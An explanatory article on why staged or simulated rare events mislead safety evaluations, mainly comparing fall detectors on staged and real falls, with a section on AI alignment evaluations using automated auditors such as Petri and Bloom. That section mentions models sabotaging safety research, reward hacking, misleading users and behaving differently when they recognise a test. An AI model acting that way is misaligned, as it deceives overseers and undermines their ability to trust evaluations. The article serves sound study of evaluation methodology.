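# How training on staged or simulated rare events misleads safety evaluations of deployed AI

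## What is a staged rare event, and why do safety tests depend on them?

A staged rare event is a deliberate imitation of an event that seldom happens or is too harmful to wait for. Engineers train and test safety systems on these imitations because they cannot collect enough real examples. A fall detector, for example, is a motion sensor, often worn at the waist, with software that raises an alarm when an older person falls and may be unable to get up or reach a phone. Testing one requires recordings of falls. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, or 300 person-years, if each person fell once every three years. With a sensor battery that lasts ten days, someone would have to start the recording 10,000 times.

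So most developers record volunteers instead. Some of the thirteen detection algorithms that Bagalà and colleagues collected came from a study in which three healthy middle-aged people dropped onto a mattress. Others came from young people falling onto large crash mats, and one from two martial arts students. Staged falls like these are quick to produce. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) uses 465 staged falls from just 14 people and a European collection of 208 verified real falls from 92 people, whose average age was 76.

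A volunteer who stages a fall knows that it is coming and that the landing will be soft. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) argue in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* that the volunteer probably suppresses the reflexes that normally help break a fall, so the sensor records a different movement from that of a real fall. Detectors do considerably worse on real falls than on staged ones.

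### The same shortage in robots and AI models

Unlike falls, which happen on their own, dangerous robot events may have to be caused before they can be recorded. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) examined whether a robot that follows spoken or written requests would leave broken glass on the floor or put plastic on a stove. Setting up such scenes with real hardware endangers the robot, the room and the people in it, so the team generated video of the scenes and ran the robot's control software inside the video. These are simulated events, meaning rare events produced in an artificial environment, which may be a physics engine, generated video or a scenario written by a language model.

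Developers of self-driving cars simulate dangerous events partly because real ones are rare. Human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They add that nearly all ordinary miles carry little information about safety, so recording more of them helps only slowly. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) uses a model that can simulate rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant in front of the car. However, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and other physical systems, notes that catastrophic failures often occur when perception, control and physical interaction go wrong together, which current simulators capture poorly.

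Tests of AI models can miss rare behaviours partly because developers test on sets many orders of magnitude smaller than the traffic a released model will meet, which is the starting point of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary sessions has about a 10% chance of catching it even once, while a million sessions of real use would produce about 100 cases. Ordinary chat logs also contain few opportunities for some behaviours, such as sabotaging safety research. A developer would like to know whether a model will do this before giving it any safety research to do, so someone has to invent the situation.

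### Two uses of staging

The word "staging" covers two practices here, and they go wrong in different ways.

One approach is to stage the event itself to train or test a detector. A volunteer falls, and an engineer checks whether the sensor detects the fall. AI researchers do the same when they instruct a model to lie and then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise the lies. The detector doesn't choose how to respond, but it can learn features of the imitation, such as the volunteer's soft landing. Similarly, a probe can learn to recognise activity that occurs when a model follows an instruction to lie but may be absent when the model lies unprompted.

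The other practice is to stage a situation, without performing the event itself, and see whether the system under test causes it. The Gemini Robotics Team put a hazard in the scene and observed how the robot's software handled it. Researchers do the same with language models when they give one a fictional job, a motive and a chance to misbehave. The choice of situation matters a great deal, because a system that behaves badly in one may behave well in another. Realism matters too, because an AI model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. An accelerometer can't do this, although the volunteer who stages a fall for it knows that the fall is fake.

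### Measuring a detector

Almost every score for a detector is calculated from four counts: correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correctly ignored events. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a trial with real falls from which all four can be obtained. Twenty-three people at raised risk of falling carried phones for a combined 2,070 days, and the software classified 14,904,000 events. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the trial's reported precision, and the remaining counts by subtraction.

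| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| No fall | 45 | 14,903,918 | 14,903,963 |

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of real occurrences that the detector catches: 27 of 37, or 73%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone, here above 99.999%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are true: 27 of 72, or 37.5%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and comes to about 0.50 here.
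- **Base rate** is how often the event occurs in the setting of use, here about one event in 400,000.

The same phone therefore scores 99.999% or 37.5%, depending on which column one reads. Of the 45 false alarms, 19 were stumbles, which a carer might still want to know about. Specificity is the weakest of these measures for falls because there is no natural way to count the times a person did not fall. Broadley and colleagues describe one set of tests in which specificity ranged from 0.83 to 0.91 under a strict definition of a non-fall and was at least 0.98 under a looser one. They recommend sensitivity, precision and F1, which don't require that count.

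Precision has a different weakness in staged tests, because it depends on the base rate, which the experimenter sets by deciding how many falls to stage. A difference between that base rate and the one in real use is a form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the examples used to build or test a system and those it processes in use. The events themselves can also differ, as when developers train a system on falls by young volunteers and sell it to people in their seventies.

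### Alignment evaluations and automated auditors

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model chooses to act as its developers and users intend, while a capability test measures what the model can do. For example, a capability test might check whether a model can hide a flaw in a piece of code, and an alignment evaluation might check whether it does so when it has the chance and nobody has asked it to.

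The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The scenarios varied in the goal of the research, the task, whether the research would alter the tested model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A grading model flagged a few transcripts as sabotage. People then read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every transcript in the sample a false alarm.

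No human played the user in these scenarios. Souly and colleagues used an automated auditor, a language model that invents or fills out a scenario, plays the people and tools in it, and records how the tested model behaves. Their version builds on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. A Petri run goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences on the situation and the behaviour of interest.
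2. The auditor model turns the seed into a plan. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, sends messages as the user, and makes up the results when the tested model opens a file or runs a command.
3. If the conversation goes nowhere, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for things like deception or flattery of the user.

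Anthropic's first trial of Petri ran 111 seeds against 14 models. The current edition, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds. Meridian is a nonprofit that took over the tool's development from Anthropic, which has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Developers now base much of what they believe about their models' conduct on scenes that another model made up.

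Petri's ability to rewind helps it find misconduct but makes it awkward for counting how often misconduct occurs. Anthropic's researchers built a companion tool for counting. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool generates many scenarios around one behaviour and reports an elicitation rate, the share of runs in which the judge scores the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. The researchers checked it on models they had instructed to show ten odd traits, and it separated nine of the ten from the unmodified models. That result supports comparisons between models but doesn't establish how common a trait is in use, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the true prevalence of most behaviours is unknown.

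### From a test result to a rate in use

What a developer, a regulator or a user usually wants to know is how often the behaviour will happen once the system is in use. That number has two ingredients for every situation the system can meet:

*rate in use = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation arises × how often the system misbehaves in it)*

Software reliability engineers have long worked this way, and they call the list of situations and their frequencies the operational profile. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) write the failure rate of an AI system as this sum, and their data show how much the profile matters. They had a small model read official hazard statements for chemicals. It made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single statement and failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. If four in five requests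 concern substances with several statements, as they assume, the model fails about 34% of the time. If only one in five does, the same model with the same test results fails about 9% of the time.

The effect is far larger with rare situations. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an old study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

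Suppose an AI model sabotages its user's work in 60% of runs of a staged scenario, and the real counterpart of that scenario comes up once in a million sessions. Suppose the model also misleads its user in some less dramatic way in 0.01% of all sessions. If the 60% rate holds in real use, a million sessions would produce an average of 0.6 cases of sabotage and 100 cases of misleading the user. The 60% figure would attract more attention, but the misleading behaviour is more than 160 times as common. One act of sabotage could still do more damage than 100 misleading answers, so a developer who cares about harm has to know how often each kind of case occurs and then weight it by severity.

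A staged test estimates only how often the system misbehaves in the situations somebody chose to stage. How often those situations arise in use has to be estimated separately. Reading the 60% as a rate of misconduct in use assumes that every session looks like the scenario. Test designers have good reason to choose unusual situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers pick test prompts for difficulty, severity or hostility, partly to stress a model in situations that are very unlikely to arise in real traffic.

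Staged tests can also underestimate how often a model misbehaves, because a clean result covers only the situations that were staged. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own finding, since a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or only in kinds of research they did not stage. If no scenario triggers a behaviour, the estimate leaves it out, however often the trigger comes up in ordinary use.

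Even what a staged test measures depends on how the test is staged. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with the same tested models and changed only the material they gave the auditor. They scored reward hacking, in which a model gets through an impossible coding task by an unintended workaround, from 1 to 10. For one pairing of auditor and tested model, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the model's earlier benchmark runs and a summary of the benchmark. For another pairing, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received a real codebase. In tests by Souly and colleagues, an auditor instructed to find misalignment changed a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework, which some models then refused.

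In principle, evaluators can correct for an unrepresentative choice of situations. Zhao describes the standard method, importance sampling, in which they test failure-prone situations more often than they occur, then weight each result by the situation's real frequency. That frequency is hard to know for rare situations. Tunctürk and colleagues use a formula that gives a range when the usage log has little data. In the formula's simplest setting, a situation that never appears in a log of a million sessions has an expected frequency between zero and one in a million, so the 60% sabotage rate above would add at most 0.6 cases per million sessions. If the log holds only 10,000 sessions, the upper end rises to about one in 10,000, and the same sabotage rate could add anywhere from 0 to 60 cases per million.

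## How much accuracy do fall detectors lose on real falls, and why?

Fall detection is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested the same detectors on both staged and real events. Detectors that catch nearly every staged fall often catch only about half of the real ones, partly because many real falls are gentler and less orderly than the falls volunteers perform.

### How a detector recognises a fall

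An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, in units of g, the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. Most detectors combine the three readings into a single magnitude:

*magnitude = √(x² + y² + z²)*

The magnitude of the measured acceleration is 1 g when the wearer stands still and drops towards zero in free fall. A textbook fall therefore produces a dip, then a sharp peak as the body hits the floor, then a steady 1 g while the wearer lies still.

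The magnitude of the acceleration is the same whichever way the sensor points, so a slipped belt doesn't affect it, but it can't show whether the wearer is upright. Detectors check posture with the axis that runs along the spine, which reads 1 g when the wearer is standing and 0 when they are lying flat. In between, it reads the cosine of the angle of lean, so 0.5 g means a lean of 60°.

Several of the detectors that Bagalà and colleagues tested sound an alarm only if three conditions are met in order. The magnitude of the acceleration must drop below 0.6 g, an impact above some threshold must follow within a second, and two seconds after the impact the acceleration along the spine must average 0.5 g or less. Some versions also require a minimum speed before the impact, which the software calculates from the depth and length of the initial drop in acceleration.

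The extra conditions are meant to prevent false alarms. Someone who drops into an armchair also produces a dip and a bump, but stays upright. However, each condition can also make the detector miss a fall. If a real fall had an 85% chance of meeting each of three independent conditions, the detector would catch only 61% of real falls (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Laboratory tests don't reveal this problem when developers tune the thresholds on the same kind of staged falls that they test on.

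Newer detectors use machine learning to learn the pattern of a fall from examples, so an engineer doesn't have to set each threshold. If those examples are staged, the detectors can go wrong in the same way.

### Thirteen detectors and 29 real falls

Developers' published laboratory results are close to perfect. *Pre-impact fall detection* (Hu and Qu, 2016) reviewed 23 studies of detectors that try to recognise a fall before the person lands, so that an airbag could inflate in time. Most reported a sensitivity above 95%. One reached 100% sensitivity and specificity with two young adults who fell sideways at fast and slow speeds.

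Bagalà and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic check of such claims against real falls. They tested the thirteen detectors on recordings of 29 falls, mostly by patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease related to Parkinson's that severely impairs balance. On average, the detectors caught 57% of the falls. The detectors also raised between 3 and 85 false alarms over a day's recording from each of three patients.

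Two of the thirteen detectors inflate that average. Bagalà and colleagues followed the developers' advice and set the thresholds for those two to fit the recorded falls, which guaranteed that they would catch all 29. The other eleven caught about 49% on average. The best of them caught 24 of the 29, or 82.8%. Its developers had reported 100% sensitivity and specificity on 240 staged falls, and 0.6 false alarms a day from healthy older people. It raised about five false alarms a day with the patients.

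Lowering the threshold is not enough to fix the problem, as one of the refitted detectors shows. It raises an alarm whenever acceleration exceeds a set level. Its developers chose 3.52 g after testing it on young people falling onto crash mats, and reported that at this level it ignored every ordinary movement. The softest of the 29 real falls peaked at 1.79 g. With the threshold set that low, the detector's specificity was 19%, and it raised 22 to 85 false alarms a day. Aderinola and colleagues treat peaks below 1.8 g as typical of normal walking, so no threshold on the peak alone can catch a fall that soft and also ignore walking.

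The posture check failed because people who landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table or a walking frame, never ended up lying flat. The eight detectors from one research group that use this check each caught fewer than 55% of the real falls, although their developers had reported 76% to 97%. Requiring a minimum speed made detectors miss more falls, because many of the patients were moving more slowly than the threshold just before they landed. The best detector, which uses different thresholds, mainly missed soft landings, such as forward falls, falls against a wall and falls onto a bed or sofa. Such falls are common. More than half of falls by older patients in acute hospital wards happen at the bedside, while moving from one seat to another, or while getting up.

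Few of the people in these recordings could get up by themselves, so someone who lands on their knees may still need the alarm that the posture check withholds. *An analytical comparison of datasets of Real-World and simulated falls* (Casilari and Silva, 2022) describes 22 real falls by 15 people from FARSEEING, the European collection of real falls. In only one of those falls did the person get up without help.

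Twenty-nine falls is a small sample. A detector that caught 24 of them could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 65% to 92%, and the uncertainty is even larger because a handful of patients contributed most of the falls. Bagalà and colleagues also discarded three falls that exceeded the sensor's range. Those were probably hard impacts, which are easy to detect, but even if every detector had caught all three, average sensitivity would have risen only from 57% to 61%.

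Trials in daily life give a similar overall figure, but results vary widely between studies. Casilari and Silva list eleven studies that recorded both the number of falls wearers had and the number the device detected. Across these studies, the devices detected 159 of 274 falls, or 58%. Most of the misses come from one nursing-home study, in which a commercial pendant detected 17 of 89 falls. In another study, a device detected one of four real falls, although it had detected 94% of the falls that 59 volunteers staged for its vendor.

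Some devices did well on real falls. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* reports that the sensor caught 12 of 15 falls in a trial with older people. A belt sensor for people with multiple sclerosis caught 50 of 54, even though its developers had refined it partly on staged falls. So staged data can contribute to a detector that works. But nearly every detector has an excellent score on staged falls, including the ones that fail on real falls, and most developers have no other score. A 2013 review that Casilari and Silva cite found that 90 of 96 studies of fall detectors had used only staged falls.

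### Training on staged falls and testing on real ones

The devices in these trials differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from staging. In a better-controlled experiment, Aderinola and colleagues trained six machine-learning detectors on staged falls from FallAllD, a public collection. They then tested each detector on staged falls held out of the training and on 150 real falls by 54 people, taken from FARSEEING, without adjusting the detectors between the two tests.

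In the test on real falls, the software examined each recording in three-second windows, starting a new one every second. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped the period from 3 seconds before impact to 20 seconds after, which is fairly lenient.

| Method | How it represents movement | F1, staged → real | Precision, staged → real | Recall, staged → real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | Neural network pre-trained on many kinds of time series | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.97 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.37 |
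| MiniRocket | Large bank of fixed filters | 0.96 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.99 → 0.36 |
| QUANT | Quantiles of short stretches of signal | 0.95 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| WEASEL | "Words" built from the signal's frequencies | 0.95 → 0.37 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.24 |
| MrSQM | "Words" built from the signal's levels | 0.94 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.42 | 0.97 → 0.67 |
| FallLM | Signal levels plus labels for the force of impact | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.67 |

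On real falls, Mantis, MiniRocket, QUANT and WEASEL all kept fairly high precision, and most of their loss in accuracy came from lower recall. WEASEL detected 95% of the staged falls and 24% of the real ones. Aderinola and colleagues conclude that these methods had learned the shape of a staged fall, so they detected only the real falls that most resembled staged ones.

This kind of failure is easy to overlook because most of the alarms are genuine and the missed falls do not appear in the detector's log. A carer who responds to the alarms will probably think the detector works well. MrSQM's failure was more visible because more than half of its alarms were false. All these precision figures would be lower in everyday use, where falls are much rarer than the one per 20 minutes in the test recordings.

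A developer who chose among the six methods by their scores on staged falls would have picked Mantis, which missed 63% of real falls. FallLM had the lowest score on staged falls and the highest on real ones. The other five methods had similar F1 scores on staged falls, from 0.94 to 0.98, but ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 on real falls. When a test is so easy that nearly every detector passes, small differences in score are weak evidence of which detector is better.

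FallLM's first place deserves little weight because Aderinola and colleagues built it themselves and its lead over QUANT is smaller than the variation between their test groups. They present it as a way to investigate the problem and don't recommend it as a product.

Some of the loss would occur with any training data, because real falls are harder to detect. When Aderinola and colleagues trained Mantis on real falls and tested it on the real falls of other people, it scored 0.83. Its drop from 0.98 to 0.50 splits into about 0.15 for the difficulty of real falls and 0.33 for training on staged ones. For WEASEL, the split is 0.14 and 0.44. These figures are rough because the researchers had far fewer real falls than staged ones to train on, and Mantis and WEASEL might have scored higher with more real falls. FallLM scored about the same on real falls whether it was trained on real falls (0.64)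 or staged ones (0.67).

### A fall as a hard impact

FallLM also helps explain the missed falls, because people can read the patterns it learns. It turns each three-second window into three letters, one for the level of movement in each second. It then labels the peak as low (below 1.8 g), medium (1.8 to 2.5 g) or high (above 2.5 g), and adds a second label for how far the peak stands out from the rest of the window. Training gives each combination of letters and labels a weight, which is positive if the combination points to a fall and negative if it points to ordinary movement.

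When the software was trained on the staged falls, all of its strongest fall patterns included the high-impact label. After training on real falls, some of the strongest had a medium impact instead. In one of these, the same three letters had a weight of +1.83 with a medium impact and −0.98 with a low impact. Many real falls have a medium impact, as do vigorous everyday movements such as climbing stairs. The software trained on the volunteers' falls learned to associate falls with hard impacts, so it missed softer falls.

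Aderinola and colleagues then replaced the impact label's three broad levels with twelve finer ones, whose boundaries they fitted to the staged data. The F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on staged falls but dropped from 0.67 to 0.46 on real falls. The twelve levels described the volunteers' impacts more precisely, but few real falls matched them. Removing the label altogether also lowered the F1 score on real falls, to 0.42, mostly because of false alarms. A developer who had only the staged scores would have adopted the twelve levels as an improvement.

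The experiment compares one staged collection with one real one, and the people in them differ in age and health, not only in whether their falls were staged. At least the direction of the result doesn't depend on this pair. Silva, Casilari and García-Bermúdez (2024), in *Cross-dataset evaluation of wearable fall detection systems using data from real falls*, trained a wide range of algorithms on many staged collections and tested them on real falls and long recordings of daily life. Sensitivity, specificity and the hourly rate of false alarms all got much worse.

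### Why staged falls differ from real ones

The most obvious difference between staged and real falls is padding. A mattress absorbs part of the impact, so staged falls should look softer than real ones. *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System* warns that the spongy cushion used in its tests could have had this effect, and that its acceleration values therefore don't reflect a real fall.

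Yet when Casilari and Silva compared 18 collections of staged falls with two of real falls, most of the staged collections had harder impacts. They measured fifteen properties of the signal in the two seconds around each impact. The average peak acceleration was 3.5 g in 49 real falls by people with multiple sclerosis, 4.6 g in the 22 real falls from FARSEEING, and 5.8 g in the staged falls from FallAllD. Twelve of the 18 staged collections had a clearly higher average peak than the falls of the people with multiple sclerosis. Of the other six, three used sensors that can't register a magnitude above about 3.5 g, two contain anomalous recordings, and one had about the same average.

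Before impact, acceleration also tended to stay low for less time in real falls than in staged ones. Its magnitude stayed below 0.9 g for 0.08 seconds on average in the falls of people with multiple sclerosis and 0.14 seconds in FARSEEING, compared with about 0.2 seconds or more in most of the staged collections.

Casilari and Silva attribute the volunteers' harder impacts to anticipation, which suppresses their protective reflexes. In one of the real falls in the FARSEEING data, by contrast, the person held on to a wall and slid slowly down onto their buttocks. If Casilari and Silva are right, the volunteers' willingness to drop raises the peak impact more than the mattress lowers it.

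The instructions given to volunteers can also make staged falls too gentle or too violent. *Comparison of acceleration signals of simulated and real-world backward falls* (Klenk, Becker and colleagues, 2011) compared five real backward falls by four older people with falls by 18 students. When the students were asked to fall backwards "as if you were a frail old person", their falls were gentler than the real ones, which had more varied acceleration and a higher maximum jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The researchers then told the students to avoid falling if they could, and suddenly released them from a backward lean. These falls were more violent than the real ones, with higher acceleration and jerk. Five real falls are too few to establish what a typical backward fall looks like, but the experiment rules out a simple correction, such as scaling every staged impact down by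 a fixed amount.

Some researchers think that no instructions would be good enough. Casilari and Silva discuss Emma Stack's argument that nobody can perform a fall, because a fall is involuntary by definition. She would call the staged version an "intentional fall event". Her point about the word is reasonable, but a detector only needs staged and real falls to produce similar signals. Two earlier research groups thought they did, since both found that real falls had broadly the same outline as staged ones. One of these groups had only five real falls and judged them mostly by eye. Similar outlines are also of limited help to a detector whose thresholds depend on the height of the peak and the length of the dip.

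Most staged falls also follow a script. The volunteer usually starts from a standstill, falls forwards, backwards or sideways in an empty room, and then lies motionless. The people in FARSEEING fell while opening a door, while picking something up or after catching themselves on a handrail. The records list the direction of 10 of the 22 falls as unknown. Some people in FARSEEING were using walking frames, which don't appear in any of the 18 staged collections.

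Staging more types of fall doesn't seem to help much. FallAllD contains 35 types, and it differs significantly from the real falls of people with multiple sclerosis on 13 of the 15 measurements. Another collection, with only one type of fall, differs on 10. A staged collection can also resemble real falls on most averages and still be poor training material. FallAllD differs from FARSEEING on only 4 measurements, although FARSEEING's 22 falls are too few to reveal smaller differences, and WEASEL's recall still fell from 95% to 24% with this pair.

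The volunteers' bodies are different too. The developers with the spongy cushion used nobody over 45, because staged falls are dangerous for older people. Even when a staged collection includes older participants, they usually perform only the everyday movements, which a detector also learns from. Casilari and Silva found that, on a notable number of measurements, many real falls resemble the volunteers' everyday movements more closely than their staged falls. In the laboratory, the gap between falls and everyday movements is so wide that a detector can draw its boundary almost anywhere inside it, but many real falls lie in that gap or among the everyday movements.

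Another possible cause is the small number of performers. Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, trained a camera system to predict falls shortly before they happen. Its F1 score was 89.0% on staged falls with full training, but 35.9% on people who were not in the training data. They attribute the drop to "intent-to-fall" cues, the small preparations a person makes before falling on purpose. But the new people were also staging their falls, so they presumably gave such cues too. It seems at least as likely that the system had learned how particular performers move. Either way, the drop doesn't measure the gap between staged and real falls, but it suggests that the 14 people who staged falls for Aderinola and colleagues may be too few, even if their falls were realistic.

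These studies don't show how much of the loss comes from anticipation, padding, scripts or the volunteers' age. None of them recorded the same people falling both on purpose and by accident, so all the causes vary together. The real falls are also unusual, since they come mostly from people with serious balance or neurological problems, and more than half of the 22 that Casilari and Silva obtained from FARSEEING happened in a rehabilitation clinic. A fit 70-year-old who trips on a kerb might fall more like a volunteer, in which case these results exaggerate the loss for such people. FARSEEING also supplied the real falls for much of this research, so the findings are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

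One experiment held the script nearly constant. In *Re-Enactment as a Method to Reproduce Real-World Fall Events*, Sczuka, Schwickert and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a single fall from FARSEEING. A 42-year-old woman with ataxia, a disorder of coordination, had stumbled over a door sill, landed on her knees and stood up again. A healthy 28-year-old woman with expertise in analysing signals from real falls acted out the fall on mattresses. She made three attempts, and between attempts the researchers compared her signal with the original and corrected the instructions.

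They measured the resemblance with dynamic time warping, which stretches one signal in time to match another as closely as possible and then averages the remaining difference, so a lower score means a closer match. The worst score, 2.53, came from the first attempt, and the best, 1.46, came from the third. For the vertical and front-to-back movements, the difference shrank by nearly 30%. By the third attempt, the signals for resting on the knees and getting up looked very similar to the originals.

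The steps before the stumble and the landing still differed from those in real falls. The mattress softened the impact, and changing the instructions couldn't correct that. Most detectors rely on the impact signal, and Sczuka and colleagues conclude that studying the impact requires recordings of real falls.

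## What narrows the gap between staged and real falls?

Developers have tried to narrow the gap by staging falls more realistically, training on real falls, generating varied artificial falls, and building detectors around physical quantities that mean the same thing in a laboratory and in a home. The evidence is best for training on real falls, and a few dozen may be enough to make a large difference.

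### Staging falls from video

Sczuka and colleagues showed that careful re-enactment can bring a staged fall closer to a real one. They measured resemblance, so their result doesn't show whether a detector trained on such falls would catch more real ones. Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) tested such a detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*. Their laboratory had earlier studied how residents of long-term care homes fall. About 48% of the falls happened while the person was walking. The most common cause was a misjudged shift of body weight (41%), followed by trips (21%), while slips caused only 3%.

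Ten young adults learned to imitate video clips of such falls. Each performed seven types of fall three times, for a total of 210 staged falls. They also performed 390 other movements, including near-falls, in which a person loses balance and recovers. Near-falls often involve high accelerations, so a detector trained without them is likely to raise false alarms.

Video is probably a better guide to real falls than written records. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, cites long-term care research in which incident reports and video agreed on the cause of imbalance only 45.5% of the time.

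The detector was simple. For each 2.5-second window, it calculated the mean and variance of acceleration along each of three axes. A support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then used those six numbers to classify the window as containing a fall or not.

Nine residents of a Canadian care home wore sensors for a total of 214 hours. One of them fell, and the detector caught the fall. It also raised 10 false alarms, or 0.05 an hour. Ten patients in Stuttgart wore sensors for 172 hours. They had progressive supranuclear palsy, as did most of the people in Bagalà and colleagues' recordings. The detector caught 7 of their 9 falls and raised 26 false alarms, or 0.15 an hour. Some of those alarms may have been real falls that the patients didn't report.

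Eight falls out of ten is well above the 57% average of the thirteen detectors that Bagalà and colleagues tested, but ten falls are too few to prove much. The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 44% to 97%. A detector that catches 57% of falls in the long run would catch at least eight out of ten in about one trial in eight. Even the confidence interval is too narrow, because it assumes the falls are independent, but both misses came from the same patient. Researchers would need about 60 falls to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points.

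It's also unclear how much of the result comes from the staging. Aziz and colleagues attribute part of it to machine learning, since most earlier detectors used fixed thresholds. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the same support vector machine on ordinary scripted falls and test it on the same real falls.

In *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection* (2021), Alizadeh, Bogdan and colleagues trained a support vector machine on an existing collection of staged falls by young volunteers, and it classified real recordings with 93% accuracy. This is weak evidence that video-based staging is unnecessary, because they had only 15 real falls and took their examples of ordinary movement from the four seconds before each one, a total of one minute. A detector that raises a false alarm every hour would probably raise none in that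 minute. By comparison, Aziz and colleagues used 386 hours of older people's recordings.

Who performs the staged falls also matters. *Use of Wearable Sensors to Assess Fall Risk in Neurological Disorders*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which Botonis and colleagues trained one model for a wearable airbag on data from stroke survivors and another on data from a control group. The model trained on stroke survivors' data detected falls significantly better.

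### Training on real falls

In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) trained and tested detectors using only real falls. They used 143 falls by 40 people from FARSEEING and 180 hours of everyday life from 15 people. No person's recordings appeared in both training and testing. Their best detector, another support vector machine, detected 81.1% of the falls with 0.56 false alarms an hour.

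They could move the alarm threshold to trade missed falls against false alarms. The last column below converts their hourly rates to a 16-hour waking day.

| Falls caught | False alarms per hour | False alarms per 16-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 64.3% | 0.11 | 2 |
| 81.1% | 0.56 | 9 |
| 93.7% | 2.78 | 44 |
| 95.1% | 5.56 | 89 |

Palmerini and colleagues consider 0.56 false alarms an hour too many for a product. Their own detector, trained on real falls, caught only 54% to 64% of falls at false-alarm rates close to those of Aziz and colleagues' detector. Aziz and colleagues' detector, trained on imitations, caught a larger share, but luck could easily explain the difference. A detector with a true sensitivity of 64% would catch at least eight out of ten falls about a quarter of the time.

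Besides real training data, features based on the stages of a fall also helped. Palmerini and colleagues measured the dip before impact, the height of the peak, the resemblance to an average fall, and how much the wearer moved over the next 24.5 seconds. They also checked whether rhythmic movement followed, since someone who is walking has probably not just fallen. When they gave the same classifier conventional features instead, such as the mean and maximum of each signal, it caught slightly more falls (83.9%) but raised 1.61 false alarms an hour.

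Aderinola and colleagues tested how many real falls a developer needs by training their six methods on random fractions of 112 real falls, from 1% to 100%, while keeping all the examples of everyday movement. Most methods came close to their best score with 28 to 56 falls (25% to 50%). Mantis scored far higher after training on real falls than on staged ones, so a few dozen real falls helped it more than several hundred staged ones.

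With only two real falls, most methods performed poorly. MrSQM and WEASEL detected nothing. Mantis was almost always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed so many falls that its F1 score was about 0.11. FallLM had the highest F1 score, about 0.35, although its precision was low and depended heavily on which two falls it received.

Despite this curve, collecting only 30 real falls may not be enough, for two reasons. First, the everyday movement in the training data was also real and came from the same collection, so it probably accounts for some of the advantage over staged data. Such movement is easy to collect, since anyone who wears a sensor for a day supplies hours of it. Second, Aderinola and colleagues drew falls at random from the whole training group, so even a quarter of the falls probably covered many different people. Thirty falls from only three patients might be much less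 useful.

Palmerini and colleagues think detectors need more real falls than their 143. The curve is compatible with this, since it shows only that more falls from the same population add little for these six methods. Falls by other kinds of people could still help.

A developer can also combine a large staged collection with a few real falls, much as robotics researchers combine simulated and real trials. *From Lab to Life*, a 2025 preprint, describes this for a wearable airbag. The training data contained 645 staged falls and 979 other movements. The real data consisted of 32 falls and 32 non-falls from 22 people with stroke or Parkinson's disease. The best model trained only on staged falls had an F1 score of 0.86 on the real events. After the researchers added some real data and adjusted the models, the best score rose to 0.93.

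If each score covers all 64 events, the number of mistakes dropped from roughly nine to four or five. The researchers also picked the best of several models each time, which tends to make both scores look better than they should. Since half of the test events were falls, the result doesn't show how often the airbag would inflate by mistake in daily life.

Still, 0.86 is a high score for a model trained only on staged falls. One possible reason is that an airbag detector works before impact, so a soft mattress can't affect its result. The easy mix of test events may matter just as much.

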